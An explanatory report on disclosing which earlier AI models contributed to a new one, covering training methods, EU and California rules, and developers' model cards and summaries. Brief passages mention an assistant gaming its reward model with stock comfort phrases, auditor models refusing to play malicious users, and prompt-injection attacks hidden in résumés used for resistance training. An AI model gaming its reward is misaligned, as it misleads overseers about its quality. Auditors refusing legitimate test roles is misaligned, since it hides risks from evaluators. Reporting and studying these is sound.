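# Disclosing which parts of a new AI model were produced by earlier models

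## How earlier models help build a new one

The lineage of an AI model is all the earlier models that contributed to it and what each one did. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. Companies that build them now use their existing models, and often other companies' models, to make the next one. An earlier model might write training text, score practice answers, write code or run safety tests. Any model that does one of these jobs is a contributing model. Developers disclose only some of these contributions, and people who work on AI policy disagree about what developers should report, to whom and in what form.

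That disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how a model is made. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), from the chip company NVIDIA, gives one of the fuller accounts. It describes how a large open model was trained and names most of the other models used in the process.

### Text, examples and teachers

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. It does this by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Ultra has 550 billion weights and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. That is too much text for people to read, so developers leave much of the selection to classifiers, small models that sort pages by quality or subject. Quality-filtered and synthetic web text together made up about 49% of the tokens in the first phase of NVIDIA's pretraining and 38% in the second.

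Some text from earlier models enters a new model's training data unintentionally, because the web now contains a great deal of machine-written text. A model that trains on too much of it can degrade, a failure that researchers call model collapse. The Chinese company DeepSeek therefore filters mass-produced and templated pages out of its web data, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). A filter like this is unlikely to catch everything, and nobody can say which models wrote the machine-written pages it misses.

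Developers also deliberately use synthetic data, which is training data that a model wrote or rewrote. NVIDIA took factual statements from encyclopedia articles and had Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, turn them into quiz questions. A larger Qwen3 model wrote 5.4 million summaries of court cases, cleaned up contracts and sorted paragraphs of judgments by their function. When NVIDIA added its legal datasets to the late stages of training for a smaller Nemotron model, the model's average score on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, rose from 64.6 to 74.7.

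A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Fine-tuning corrects this with a smaller set of worked examples, which people used to write. For Ultra, other companies' models wrote millions of them. Two DeepSeek models supplied 3.7 million mathematics solutions, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote out the reasoning for competitive programming problems. For everyday chat, a model named GLM-5 drafted several replies to each prompt, and an NVIDIA judge model picked the best. GLM-5 then wrote the user's next messages to continue the conversation. For office tasks, NVIDIA identifies the model only as "a strong model". People still did some of the work, with data vendors curating the hardest search questions and human checkers reviewing samples of the best and worst machine translations of the safety examples.

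Training one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher) goes by the name of distillation, and fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is its plainest form. NVIDIA also used a closer kind of imitation. Its engineers trained more than ten specialist teachers for fields such as software engineering, search and office work. The student then wrote its own answers, and for every token the matching teacher computed how probable it would have made that token. The training signal at each token is

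log p(teacher) − log p(student).

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the student gives it 0.25, the signal is log 2, or about +0.69, and the update makes the student more likely to produce that token. If the student gives the token a higher probability than the teacher does, the signal is negative. On GDPval, a benchmark of professional office tasks, this procedure and a short warm-up on data similar to the teacher's raised the student's score from 28.9 to 46.7, close to the teacher's 49.5. DeepSeek distilled more than ten teachers into one student in much the same way, but compared teacher and student probabilities across the whole vocabulary at each position.

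An earlier model can also contribute to a new one indirectly, through another model. NVIDIA trained its general reasoning teacher on 40 billion machine-generated tokens, most of them from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and used GPT-OSS-120B to check the science and mathematics solutions. Ultra then learned from that teacher, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro is plainly part of Ultra's lineage, even though Ultra never trained directly on the DeepSeek text.

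### Turning a judge's preference into training

A model trained by imitation becomes roughly as good as its examples. In reinforcement learning, the model instead attempts a task and receives a score, called the reward signal, and training adjusts its weights to favour whatever scored well. An ordinary program can sometimes produce this score. For software engineering, NVIDIA ran hidden tests on the model's code and rewarded a pass. Nobody can write a test like that for tact or helpfulness, so developers first paid people to compare pairs of answers and later used a model to compare them.

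The method goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels of harm. They began with 182,831 prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. People had written 42,496 of these, and a model had written the rest. The assistant wrote two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model then received the conversation, the two answers marked A and B, and one of 16 written principles picked at random. One principle was to favour whatever "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

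Bai and colleagues wanted each label to show more than which response the feedback model preferred, so they took the probabilities the model gave to replying "A" and "B" and rescaled them to add up to one. If the model gave A 0.6 and B 0.2, the label was 0.75 in favour of A, which keeps some record of how close the choice was.

These labels went into training yet another model, the preference model or reward model, which assigns a single number to any answer. In the usual formulation, if answers A and B get the numbers r(A) and r(B), the implied probability that A is better is

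1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

and training adjusts the reward model until its implied probabilities match the labels. A label of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 between the two numbers. The team mixed the 182,831 machine-labelled comparisons for harmlessness with 135,296 human ones for helpfulness. Then came the reinforcement learning proper: the assistant wrote fresh answers, the reward model scored them, and each update made high-scoring answers more likely. By this point the feedback model has left the scene. Its preferences survive only in the reward model's scores, and through them in the assistant's weights.

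Older methods also trained a reward model, but on labels from people rather than from a model. Crowdworkers rated assistants trained with the model's labels as less harmful than ones trained on human feedback. With too much training, the assistant still gamed its score by adding stock comfort such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts.

DeepSeek has since dropped the separate numerical reward model. For tasks that no program can check, *DeepSeek-V4* describes training in which the model judges its own attempts against rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. DeepSeek trains the model to judge and answer together, and needs only a small set of human annotations. It calls the resulting scores "highly robust". NVIDIA's engineers seem warier. They saw larger models increasingly exploit the weaknesses of smaller judges, so they built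 a new judge from Ultra's own fine-tuned version, but they concede that judges of this type still fail in a substantial number of cases.

Models can also write the grading criteria. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) trained models to give long answers with fewer fabrications, using rubrics written by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each rubric listed key points and marked the ones that an answer must include.

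### Testing, and the research around it

Before release, developers test a model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. People used to do this by conversing with the model and trying to trip it up, but now another model often does it instead. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, describes a framework named Petri in which an auditor model invents a scenario, simulates the tools available to the tested model, and converses with it over many turns. Anthropic used similar auditing agents on its model Claude Opus 4 before release. According to *ANCHOR*, existing auditors tend to refuse when asked to play a malicious user, or fail to get a working harmful result from the tested model, and either failure makes that model look safer than it is.

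Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, includes an automated behavioural audit and Claude's review of the alignment assessment. Outside testers and paid crowdworkers also took part in the evaluation. One model's attacks on another can also become training material. NVIDIA had an older Nemotron model rewrite malicious instructions hidden in documents such as résumés and support tickets until a smaller Nemotron obeyed them. NVIDIA kept only the attacks that worked and used them to train for resistance to such instructions.

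Then there is the research that decides how all of these steps should go. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide it into four activities:

- coming up with ideas and ranking them
- designing experiments, which includes writing the code and collecting the data
- running the experiments
- analysing the results

Earlier models now play some part in each stage of building a new one. They can predict which of two research ideas will do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts, and they draw charts and look for patterns across experiments. Their use is most advanced in coding. Chan and colleagues cite a figure that AI generates half of Google's new code. When they wrote, there was still little evidence that models help troubleshoot large training runs.

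### Five kinds of contribution

An earlier model can provide the starting weights for a new one, in place of random values. It can contribute data by writing, rewriting or selecting training text, and reward signals by judging answers during training. It can also help with evaluation by writing, running or grading tests, and with research by producing code, experimental designs and analysis. Distillation counts as data when the new model trains on text the earlier model wrote, and as a reward signal when the earlier model scores text the new model wrote.

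An invented case helps to keep these apart. A developer trains Model C from scratch with help from two older models, A and B. The lineage of Model C looks like this:

- Weights: none
- Data: Model A rewrote part of the pretraining text
- Reward signals: Model B judged Model C's answers during training
- Evaluation: Model B wrote Model C's safety tests and graded the results
- Research work: none

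Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, displays "model trees" that link a model to others built from it, though Wang, Norozi Iranzad and colleagues (2024) noted in *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* that it did so only in a limited way. Even a perfect tree that tracks inherited weights would show no ancestors for Model C, because none of Model A's or Model B's weights went into it. Model A influenced Model C through text. Model B's judgments adjusted weights that Model C already had, and its safety tests may have affected only the developer's decision to release Model C.

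*EngGPT2* (2026) describes a real example, a language model whose training data included an NVIDIA dataset that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models had generated. Training on this dataset doesn't copy any weights from those models, but anyone who distributes a model trained on it takes on legal obligations from the Qwen and DeepSeek licences.

Reconstructing links between models afterwards is slow. Wang and colleagues looked for medical AI models that depended on PLIP, a model for pathology images whose training data may have included illegal material. They found four by reading papers and documentation one at a time, which took more than 60 hours.

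### Model cards and datasheets

Developers have standard forms for describing datasets and models, but researchers designed them when people did nearly all of the work described above. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) took the idea from electronics, where even the simplest component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. They ask dataset builders who collected the data, giving "students, crowdworkers, contractors" as examples, and how much those people were paid. They mention a model once as a possible source of data, such as a guess at a person's age or the language of a text. But they state explicitly that they did not intend datasheets for tracking provenance.

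A few months later, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card, a record of one or two pages to accompany each released model, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented at a conference in January 2019. They were responding to failures such as commercial face recognition that worked badly on darker-skinned women, and they mainly asked for test results broken down by group. Their two sample cards covered a smile detector and a filter for toxic comments. Their questions about how the data was made covered who had labelled it, under what instructions and for what pay. They accepted that a developer might be unable to describe the training data in any detail.

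System cards later extended the format from a single model to a whole product and its safeguards. By 2024 many developers were publishing model cards or system cards, but *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, found that they varied widely in breadth and depth. Meta listed the sources of LLaMA's training data with percentages, but later described LLaMA 2's data only as a "new mix" from public sources.

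Anthropic's card from September 2026 still reflects the original assumptions. It is more than 200 pages long and has a separate section on crowdworkers, which includes the company's policy on their pay and working conditions. The section on training data mentions contributing models only in the phrase "synthetic data generated by other models" and does not name them.

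## What the law requires and what developers report

None of the main laws on AI disclosure requires a developer to list every model that contributed to a new one. The European Union comes closest, because companies that offer general-purpose AI models there must publish a summary of the training content, and one part of the form covers text and feedback from other models. California's law on training data requires developers to disclose whether they used synthetic data, but not which models generated it. California and New York have also passed laws on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, but these focus on risks and safeguards and barely address which earlier models contributed.

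### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model, usually the company that built it, to publish a summary of the model's training content. The rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027. Providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary must cover every stage of training, from pretraining to alignment, and open models are not exempt.

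Section 2.5 of the form covers synthetic data that the provider made, or had someone else make, to train the new model "directly on the outputs of another AI model". The Commission's examples are distillation and AI feedback in reinforcement learning, so a reward signal from an AI judge counts. The provider fills in two boxes. In the first, it names any general-purpose models it used that are on the market and links to their summaries where these exist. In the second, it gives "information about" any other models it used, including its own unreleased ones, but does not have to name them.

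That information can include a general description of what the unreleased model was itself trained on. The Commission added this to stop providers from avoiding the rest of the form. Otherwise a company could train a private model on scraped novels, train its public model on the private model's output, and never mention the novels.

If every provider supplied the links between summaries, a reader could trace a new model back to the models that helped train it, and then to the models that helped train those. But many contributions fall outside the form, or are reported in a part of it without naming the contributing model.

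Providers don't have to report models that "clean or enrich data", for example by writing captions for images. This presumably exempts the classifiers that pick out good web pages for pretraining. Rewritten text is harder to classify. A model that turns an encyclopedia article into quiz questions has surely produced synthetic data, and one that strips menus out of a web page has only cleaned it. Developers also have models rephrase whole documents, which could count as either, and the Commission offers no test for deciding.

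Free public datasets go in a different section, even when a model generated them. In that section, a provider must name a dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data used for its modality, such as text or images, and can describe the rest in general terms. EngGPT2, for example, was trained on an NVIDIA dataset generated by Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. Its developers could fill in the form correctly by naming only the dataset, and readers would have to look up which models generated it.

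The form has a separate box, "model dependencies", for inherited weights. It applies only if the new model is a modification, such as a fine-tuned version, of a general-purpose model already on the EU market, so a provider that starts from an unreleased model has nothing to enter. Providers also don't have to disclose what proportion of the training data came from each source. They report the amount of text in one of three size ranges, the largest being "more than 10 trillion tokens", for all sources together. A developer that took a thousand examples from an older model could therefore publish the same summary as one that took half its training text from that model.

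Article 53(1)(d) is about the content used for training, so it doesn't cover evaluation or research work. In the invented case of Model C, the developer would report that Model B judged Model C's answers during training, but would not have to report that Model B also wrote and graded the safety tests.

The summary's purpose helps explain these gaps. The Commission intends it mainly for copyright holders and others who may have legal rights over the data. It also mentions researchers who want to study risks associated with the data, and companies that build on the model and want to know how diverse its sources are. It discusses distillation in connection with competition, and hopes that companies will be able to see how others have used their models. The summary doesn't seem to have been designed for tracing a fault from one model to the next, though some of the same information would help.

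The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, couldn't enforce any of this in the first year, before its powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it doesn't plan to check whether particular works went into the training data.

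### The EU's confidential form

The AI Act also requires providers to keep technical documentation for regulators. Many providers use the Model Documentation Form in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025. This form covers more of a model's lineage than the public summary does. Providers describe how they obtained their training, testing and validation data, including the models and methods they used to generate any synthetic data. The form could therefore reveal that a model wrote test questions, which the public summary would miss.

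The public does not see the answers, which the AI Office and national authorities can request but must keep confidential. The AI Act exempts most open models from this documentation duty, and companies are free not to sign the code. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security, not the one on transparency.

Neither form has a question about the automation of AI research. The EU's AI Office did include the topic in a review of technological developments that it presented at a meeting of the AI Act's Advisory Forum on 16 November 2026, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

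### State laws in the US

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI. Orr (2026) explains in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training data in twelve categories. The last category is whether the system "used or continuously uses synthetic data generation in its development". Developers may add what the synthetic data was for, but the statute doesn't require them to do so or to identify the model that produced the data.

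The definition of synthetic data generation is also fairly narrow. It covers using seed data to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. A model rewriting web pages fits this definition. A model writing out solutions to mathematics problems fits less clearly, and an AI judge giving scores hardly fits.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace the bill's development in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. They describe the item on synthetic data as covering how developers generated it, which is broader than the statute's wording. A California Assembly committee defended the item by citing the risks of bias and model collapse, so one reason for it was quite close to a concern with lineage. Opponents of the bill raised concerns about trade secrets, vague definitions and technical feasibility, and amendments reduced the required "description" of the data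 to a high-level summary.

Enforcement of AB 2013 looks weak. The law doesn't put any agency in charge, and Shen and colleagues expect the state attorney general to rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can also sue under that law, but only if they lost money because of the missing disclosure, and they can't collect penalties. xAI has challenged AB 2013 in federal court, arguing that it forces companies to give up trade secrets and compels speech. The court ruled against xAI in March 2026. The company is appealing, but AB 2013 remains in force for now.

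California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, addresses catastrophic risk and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new model. The framework must cover risks from "the internal use of its frontier models". The companies must also send summaries of any assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another schedule.

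A developer that has a model write code for its successor is using that model internally, so an assessment could cover this work as a possible source of danger. But SB 53 doesn't require the developer to record which model worked on which successor, and the assessment summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined distillation, and a smaller model trained on a frontier model's output could also count as a frontier model if the training cost more than $5 million. That version didn't require developers to publish anything about distillation. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act close to SB 53. Illinois's SB 315 is another frontier safety law.

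The table sets the EU's two forms and California's two laws against the five kinds of contribution.

| | Weights | Data | Reward signals | Evaluation | Research work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | If the new model modifies one on the EU market | Yes, except cleaning and enrichment | Yes | No | No |
| EU confidential form | If the new model modifies one on the market | Yes | Partly, in the description of training methods | Synthetic test data only | No |
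| AB 2013 | No | Only whether the developer used synthetic data | No | No | No |
| SB 53 | No | No | No | No | Only as a possible source of catastrophic risk |

### What developers name

Before enforcement of the EU's rule began, OpenAI used much the same sentence about training data in successive system cards. The version in its December 2025 *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers GPT-5.2, lists public information from the internet, information from third-party partners, and information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". It doesn't mention synthetic data. The sentence isn't false, because the word "including" before the list leaves room for other sources, but a reader would conclude that people had produced everything GPT-5.2 learned from.

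OpenAI's statement under AB 2013 gives almost the same list and then adds, "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." The statement covers the company's systems in general, so it doesn't establish what went into GPT-5.2. But the statute led OpenAI to disclose something the card didn't, even though it required only a yes or no on synthetic data.

In February 2026 OpenAI described its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". No law required this disclosure. The team had used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. Of the five kinds of contribution, this is research work and some evaluation. It fits awkwardly in a list of earlier models because the contributor was an unfinished version of the same model. The statement made the model look good at its launch, and OpenAI gave no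 measure of how much the early versions had contributed.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published nine months after the GPT-5.2 card, is more specific. In the synthetic data section, OpenAI writes that it used its own general-purpose models, "including GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4". It named them largely because the EU's form has a box for this information.

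The answer still leaves out a good deal:

- It doesn't match the three models to tasks, so any of them might have written web text, solved mathematics problems or judged answers.
- "Including" suggests that there may be others.
- The form calls for links to the three models' own summaries, and OpenAI gives none.
- "GPT-5.6" isn't a single model. It comes in at least three versions, called Luna, Sol and Terra.

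In the box for other models, OpenAI reports "specialized internal and third-party models" without naming any. It lists what they may have produced, such as examples for coding, reasoning, safety and evaluation. If any of the third-party models is a general-purpose model on the market, it should be named in the first box. OpenAI's answer is therefore complete only if all the third-party models are something else, such as narrow or unreleased models, which readers have no way to check.

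OpenAI describes its new model under "model dependencies" as "not a modification or a fine-tune" of any earlier one. This describes only the model's weights, so someone who stopped reading there could easily conclude that no earlier model had contributed, although the same document names three that did. Google used nearly identical words in its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro, which also lists AI-generated synthetic data among its sources without naming the model that generated it. Google's statement under AB 2013 is broader still, covering all of its generative AI, from advertising to YouTube to Gemini, in one short text.

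Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 has the same gap in its section on training data, though other parts of the card give much more detail about Claude's role in safety testing. Shen and colleagues compared the AB 2013 statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and judged Anthropic's the most detailed. They didn't think any of the three had enough detail to change how developers handle training data.

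NVIDIA's report on Nemotron 3 Ultra links most of the contributing models to particular datasets and stages, which shows that a developer can disclose much more. NVIDIA has reasons to be open that OpenAI and Anthropic don't share: it gives its models away, makes its money from chips, and worked largely with openly licensed teacher models.

| Developer and model | Contributing models named | What the developer says they did |
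|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Three of its own; other internal and third-party models unnamed | Generated synthetic data, with no task given for any named model |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | None in the section on training data | Generated synthetic data |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | None in the model card | Synthetic data appears only as a category |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 Ultra | Most, including other companies' | Specific datasets, teaching and judging, by stage |

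Licences and terms of use may partly explain why some developers don't name the earlier models they used. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing ones. A rival that had done so and then named a GPT model in its EU summary would be publishing evidence that it had broken those terms. Shen and colleagues suggest that disclosure rules might discourage companies from using competitors' output this way. The rules might also encourage vague answers, which are easier to give without enforcement.

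### Did the EU's rule work?

At first, hardly any developers complied. In December 2025, four months after the duty began, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reported no meaningful summary for OpenAI's GPT-5 models, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's newest models, all released after the deadline.

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz published the first systematic study, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. Smaller developers had published four. A fifth document, for Microsoft's Phi-4, resembled the form but didn't mention the AI Act. They scored it anyway, reasoning that anyone looking for Microsoft's summary would assume this was it.

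They split the form into 242 questions, such as whether the provider had given a contact address. They scored each answer 1, 0.5 or 0 and weighted it by importance. They then averaged the weighted scores into separate grades for transparency (whether the information is present and clear) and usefulness (whether someone could act on it). One person did the scoring and another checked it, so there is no independent second set of scores to compare.

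Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, while Phi-4 got 33% and 25%. Phi-4 relied heavily on synthetic text but got only 9% for transparency on synthetic data, the section that matters most for lineage. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 got 60% on the same section because its summary lacked the box for models on the market, and Hugging Face had put those models' details in the box for other models. High scores also need careful reading, because a provider that truthfully answers that it used no synthetic data skips the remaining questions and can get full marks there.

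By 7 August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab, Blankvoort and Pandit's research group in Dublin, had found 39 summaries, which it discussed in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Most averaged a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The lab complained that phrases such as "may use" leave it unclear whether a company did something, and it found similar problems in the answers on synthetic data. It found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax.

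By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries, now including some from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance. It also listed 46 models that appeared to need a summary but didn't have one. Of the 64 graded summaries, nearly three quarters got a C or C+ for transparency. Every graded summary from OpenAI and Anthropic got a D+ for usefulness. The top grades went mostly to small European projects, several of which release their training data.

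The prospect of fines probably got companies to publish, given how few had done so before, but it did much less for the quality of what they published. The grades reflect the lab's own reading of the law and count optional questions as mandatory, so a C doesn't show that a company broke the rules. They also cover other topics, from web crawlers to copyright, so the B that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family got for transparency is weak evidence of how well NVIDIA named its contributing models.

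The tracker does show that a reader tracing the lineage of Nemotron 3 Ultra or GPT-6 Astra through the links the form calls for will usually get stuck after one step. Three of the main outside contributors to Nemotron 3 Ultra were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3. DeepSeek's V4 has a summary, graded D+ in both categories. GPT-OSS is listed as missing one. Qwen3 came out before August 2025, so its developer has until August 2027 to publish one. Tracing GPT-6 Astra is little easier. For GPT-5.6, the lab found a summary for Luna but none for Sol or Terra, and for GPT-5.4 it found one only for the Nano version.

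### Scoring transparency across companies and releases

The best-known measure of openness among AI developers is a scorecard from Stanford University. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13, including Chinese companies for the first time. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports on their own flagship models. The Stanford team compiled the reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40, though some of that fall may come from the new criteria and the larger group of companies. The Index also assessed models that are now old, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

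Its "model dependencies" indicator is the closest any major audit comes to testing lineage disclosure. A developer gets the point by giving a comprehensive account of the models that the new one "directly depends on or is derived from", including the method, such as fine-tuning, merging or distillation, or by stating that there were none. The indicator is broader than the EU's box of the same name, which covers only modified models, but it still doesn't cover a model's full lineage. An AI judge might count as a dependency, but a model that wrote code for the training run or graded the safety tests almost certainly wouldn't.

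*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) uses 24 of the Index's indicators to check whether developers maintain their disclosures from one release to the next. The October 2026 audit covers 41 entries from 17 model families, where an entry is a release or a group of variants that share documentation. All are text models with publicly downloadable weights, so GPT-6 Astra, Claude and Gemini are absent. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and both researchers then checked every one against the documents. The second researcher reviewed the first's work, so the audit doesn't test whether two people scoring independently would agree.

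The mean score was 8.90 out of 24. Projects that release training code and data averaged 16.07, and those that release little beyond the weights averaged 5.19. Part of the gap exists because releasing code and data earns points. In 24 comparisons between one release and the next, the score fell in 11, rose in only six and stayed the same in seven. Developers lost credit on an indicator 38 times and gained it 28 times.

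Of the 41 entries, 17 got the point for model dependencies. The full table of results shows three gains (Qwen 3, Ministral 3 and OLMo 2) and three losses (Phi 3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and OLMo 3) in the 24 comparisons. None of the Llama, Gemma or Falcon entries had the point. At least in this sample, this kind of disclosure isn't disappearing, but there's no sign of it becoming routine.

The Allen Institute for AI, which makes OLMo, is among the most open developers. Its OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 models both scored 17. OLMo 3 gained points for describing its web crawling, the subjects its data covers and its hardware, but lost points on disclosing the computing used, the provider of that computing, and model dependencies. The total score therefore doesn't reflect that the documentation no longer met the standard on where the model came from.

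A zero in this audit means that the documents didn't meet the whole requirement. A developer could score zero on model dependencies by using earlier models without disclosing them, naming only some of them, naming them without giving the method, or using none and forgetting to say so. Islam and Zaman counted information from an earlier release only if the new documents made clear that it still applied, so a developer could also lose the point without changing its practices. OLMo 3's zero therefore doesn't show that its developers had begun to hide their use of an earlier model.

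The scoring is equally strict elsewhere. Meta disclosed the computing budget for Llama 3.1, 3.8 × 10^25 operations, but scored zero because it hadn't explained how it measured or estimated the figure. A zero therefore doesn't show that a resource went unused. Nor does a one show that a model had ancestors, since a developer earns the point either by listing them all or by stating that there were none.

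The audit also covers only pretraining, so it doesn't count what developers disclose about fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, where models such as Nemotron 3 Ultra get much of their help from other models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost its point for model dependencies even though DeepSeek describes at some length the distillation it carried out later in training. The audit therefore can't show whether developers are getting better or worse at reporting that kind of help.

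Islam and Zaman recommend that developers state with each release which earlier descriptions still apply, which have changed, and where to find the evidence. This would take little work. For lineage, a developer with nothing new to report would have to say so, and readers would no longer have to guess what a missing answer meant.

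## The case for a public record of every contributing model

The most demanding of the four main views is that developers should publish a lineage record with every model that lists each contributing model and what it did. No organisation has asked for exactly this. The case for it draws on work by researchers who map how open models depend on each other and by security agencies that already want a similar inventory for ordinary software.

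The main argument for a public record is that people often discover a model's faults only after others have built on it. Wang and colleagues found this with PLIP, the pathology model whose descendants took them so long to trace. PLIP's developers had used 32,000 images from LAION-5B, a huge public image collection, without filtering rigorously for child sexual abuse material. The Stanford Internet Observatory later found hundreds of known images of such abuse in the collection. PLIP also learned from posts on Twitter, now X, which has since changed its rules on data use. Researchers who had built on PLIP in good faith now faced an ethical problem and possibly a legal one, and nobody had a list of them.

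Researchers also need lineage to interpret results. Suppose a team reports that its new training method beats an older one, but the team also used a stronger teacher model. The gain might come entirely from the teacher. Wang and colleagues argue that standard records would help conference reviewers tell whether a gain came from a better algorithm or a larger upstream model.

Licence holders need to know what each contributing model did, as well as its name. Stalnaker, in *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, cites Meta's Llama 3 licence, which allows people to fine-tune the model but not to train a competing model on its outputs. The licence also requires the names of derived models to begin with "llama3". Of 3,335 models that declared this licence in July 2024, only 473 had such a name.

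Licence information can also disappear when new models are built from earlier ones. Stalnaker compared 274,104 pairs of parent and child models and found different licences in 24% of them. In nearly a third of those cases, the parent had a licence and the child declared none. Some of the differences may be legal, but a missing licence was rarely restored in later descendants.

The main reason to make the record public is that developers don't know most of the people who need it. A company that gives away a model doesn't know who has fine-tuned it or trained on its output, so it can't warn them privately. Model publishers might benefit too. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) found that users who can't resolve their doubts about a poorly documented model often abandon it for another.

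### The unified model record

In 2024, Wang and colleagues turned this argument into a concrete proposal called the unified model record. They thought model cards were failing because most are free text. Even when cards name the models they build on, a program can't reliably search thousands of them to find every model built on PLIP, for example. There was also no central, reliable collection of cards, and developers had little incentive to write them consistently.

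A unified model record is instead a structured file that both people and programs can read. It has four main parts or properties:

- links to the upstream models and datasets
- a version number, so that a later model can point to the exact release it used
- evaluation results in a standard form
- a format that software can convert into a web page, a PDF or a diagram of the model's ancestry

A fine-tuned model inherits most of its design from its base model, so its record can reuse most of the base model's entries. Companies could keep private records and combine them with the public ones. If someone found a fault in a model, the system would follow the links between records and alert the owners of models built on that one. Programmers already have tools that do this for software packages.

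Wang and colleagues had published just over 50 records when they described the system, at a time when Hugging Face hosted more than 700,000 models. They also said they didn't want to force companies with closed models to disclose proprietary details. Publishing a record for every model, including GPT-6 Astra, would therefore go considerably further than they proposed.

Experience with social media suggests that a voluntary system might not last. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues write in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* that by 2021, 88 technology companies had published reports on matters such as government takedown requests, but new voluntary reporting by the major platforms then fell steeply. Each company had also chosen what to count and how, so readers couldn't compare the reports. They conclude that someone other than the developer should specify what AI transparency reports contain.

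### From software components to contributing models

Much of the later work has built on the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. An accounting program might include a library for handling dates, which in turn includes a library for time zones. According to CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners abroad, the list should include all of these components. Each entry gives the component's name, version, producer and licence, and a hash, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if the file does. It also shows which component includes which.

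When someone finds a security hole in a time zone library, a program's users can check whether that library is on the program's list of components. If it isn't, they can conclude that the hole doesn't affect them only if the list is complete. CISA therefore asks authors to mark missing information as unknown or withheld. Every new version of the program needs a new list.

Models don't fit this scheme well, because CISA defines a dependency as a component that another component needs to operate. The accounting program needs its date library in this sense, but a student model still runs after its teacher has been deleted. A bill of materials for AI therefore has to include models that helped make the product but are no longer part of it.

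Two widely used formats now have versions for AI. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added profiles for models and datasets in April 2024. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba et al., 2025) describes how 92 people considered 103 possible fields over 82 meetings and settled on 36. They made only a few of these mandatory because they cared more about adoption than completeness. CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, treats a model as a component and attaches information about its datasets, licence and limitations.

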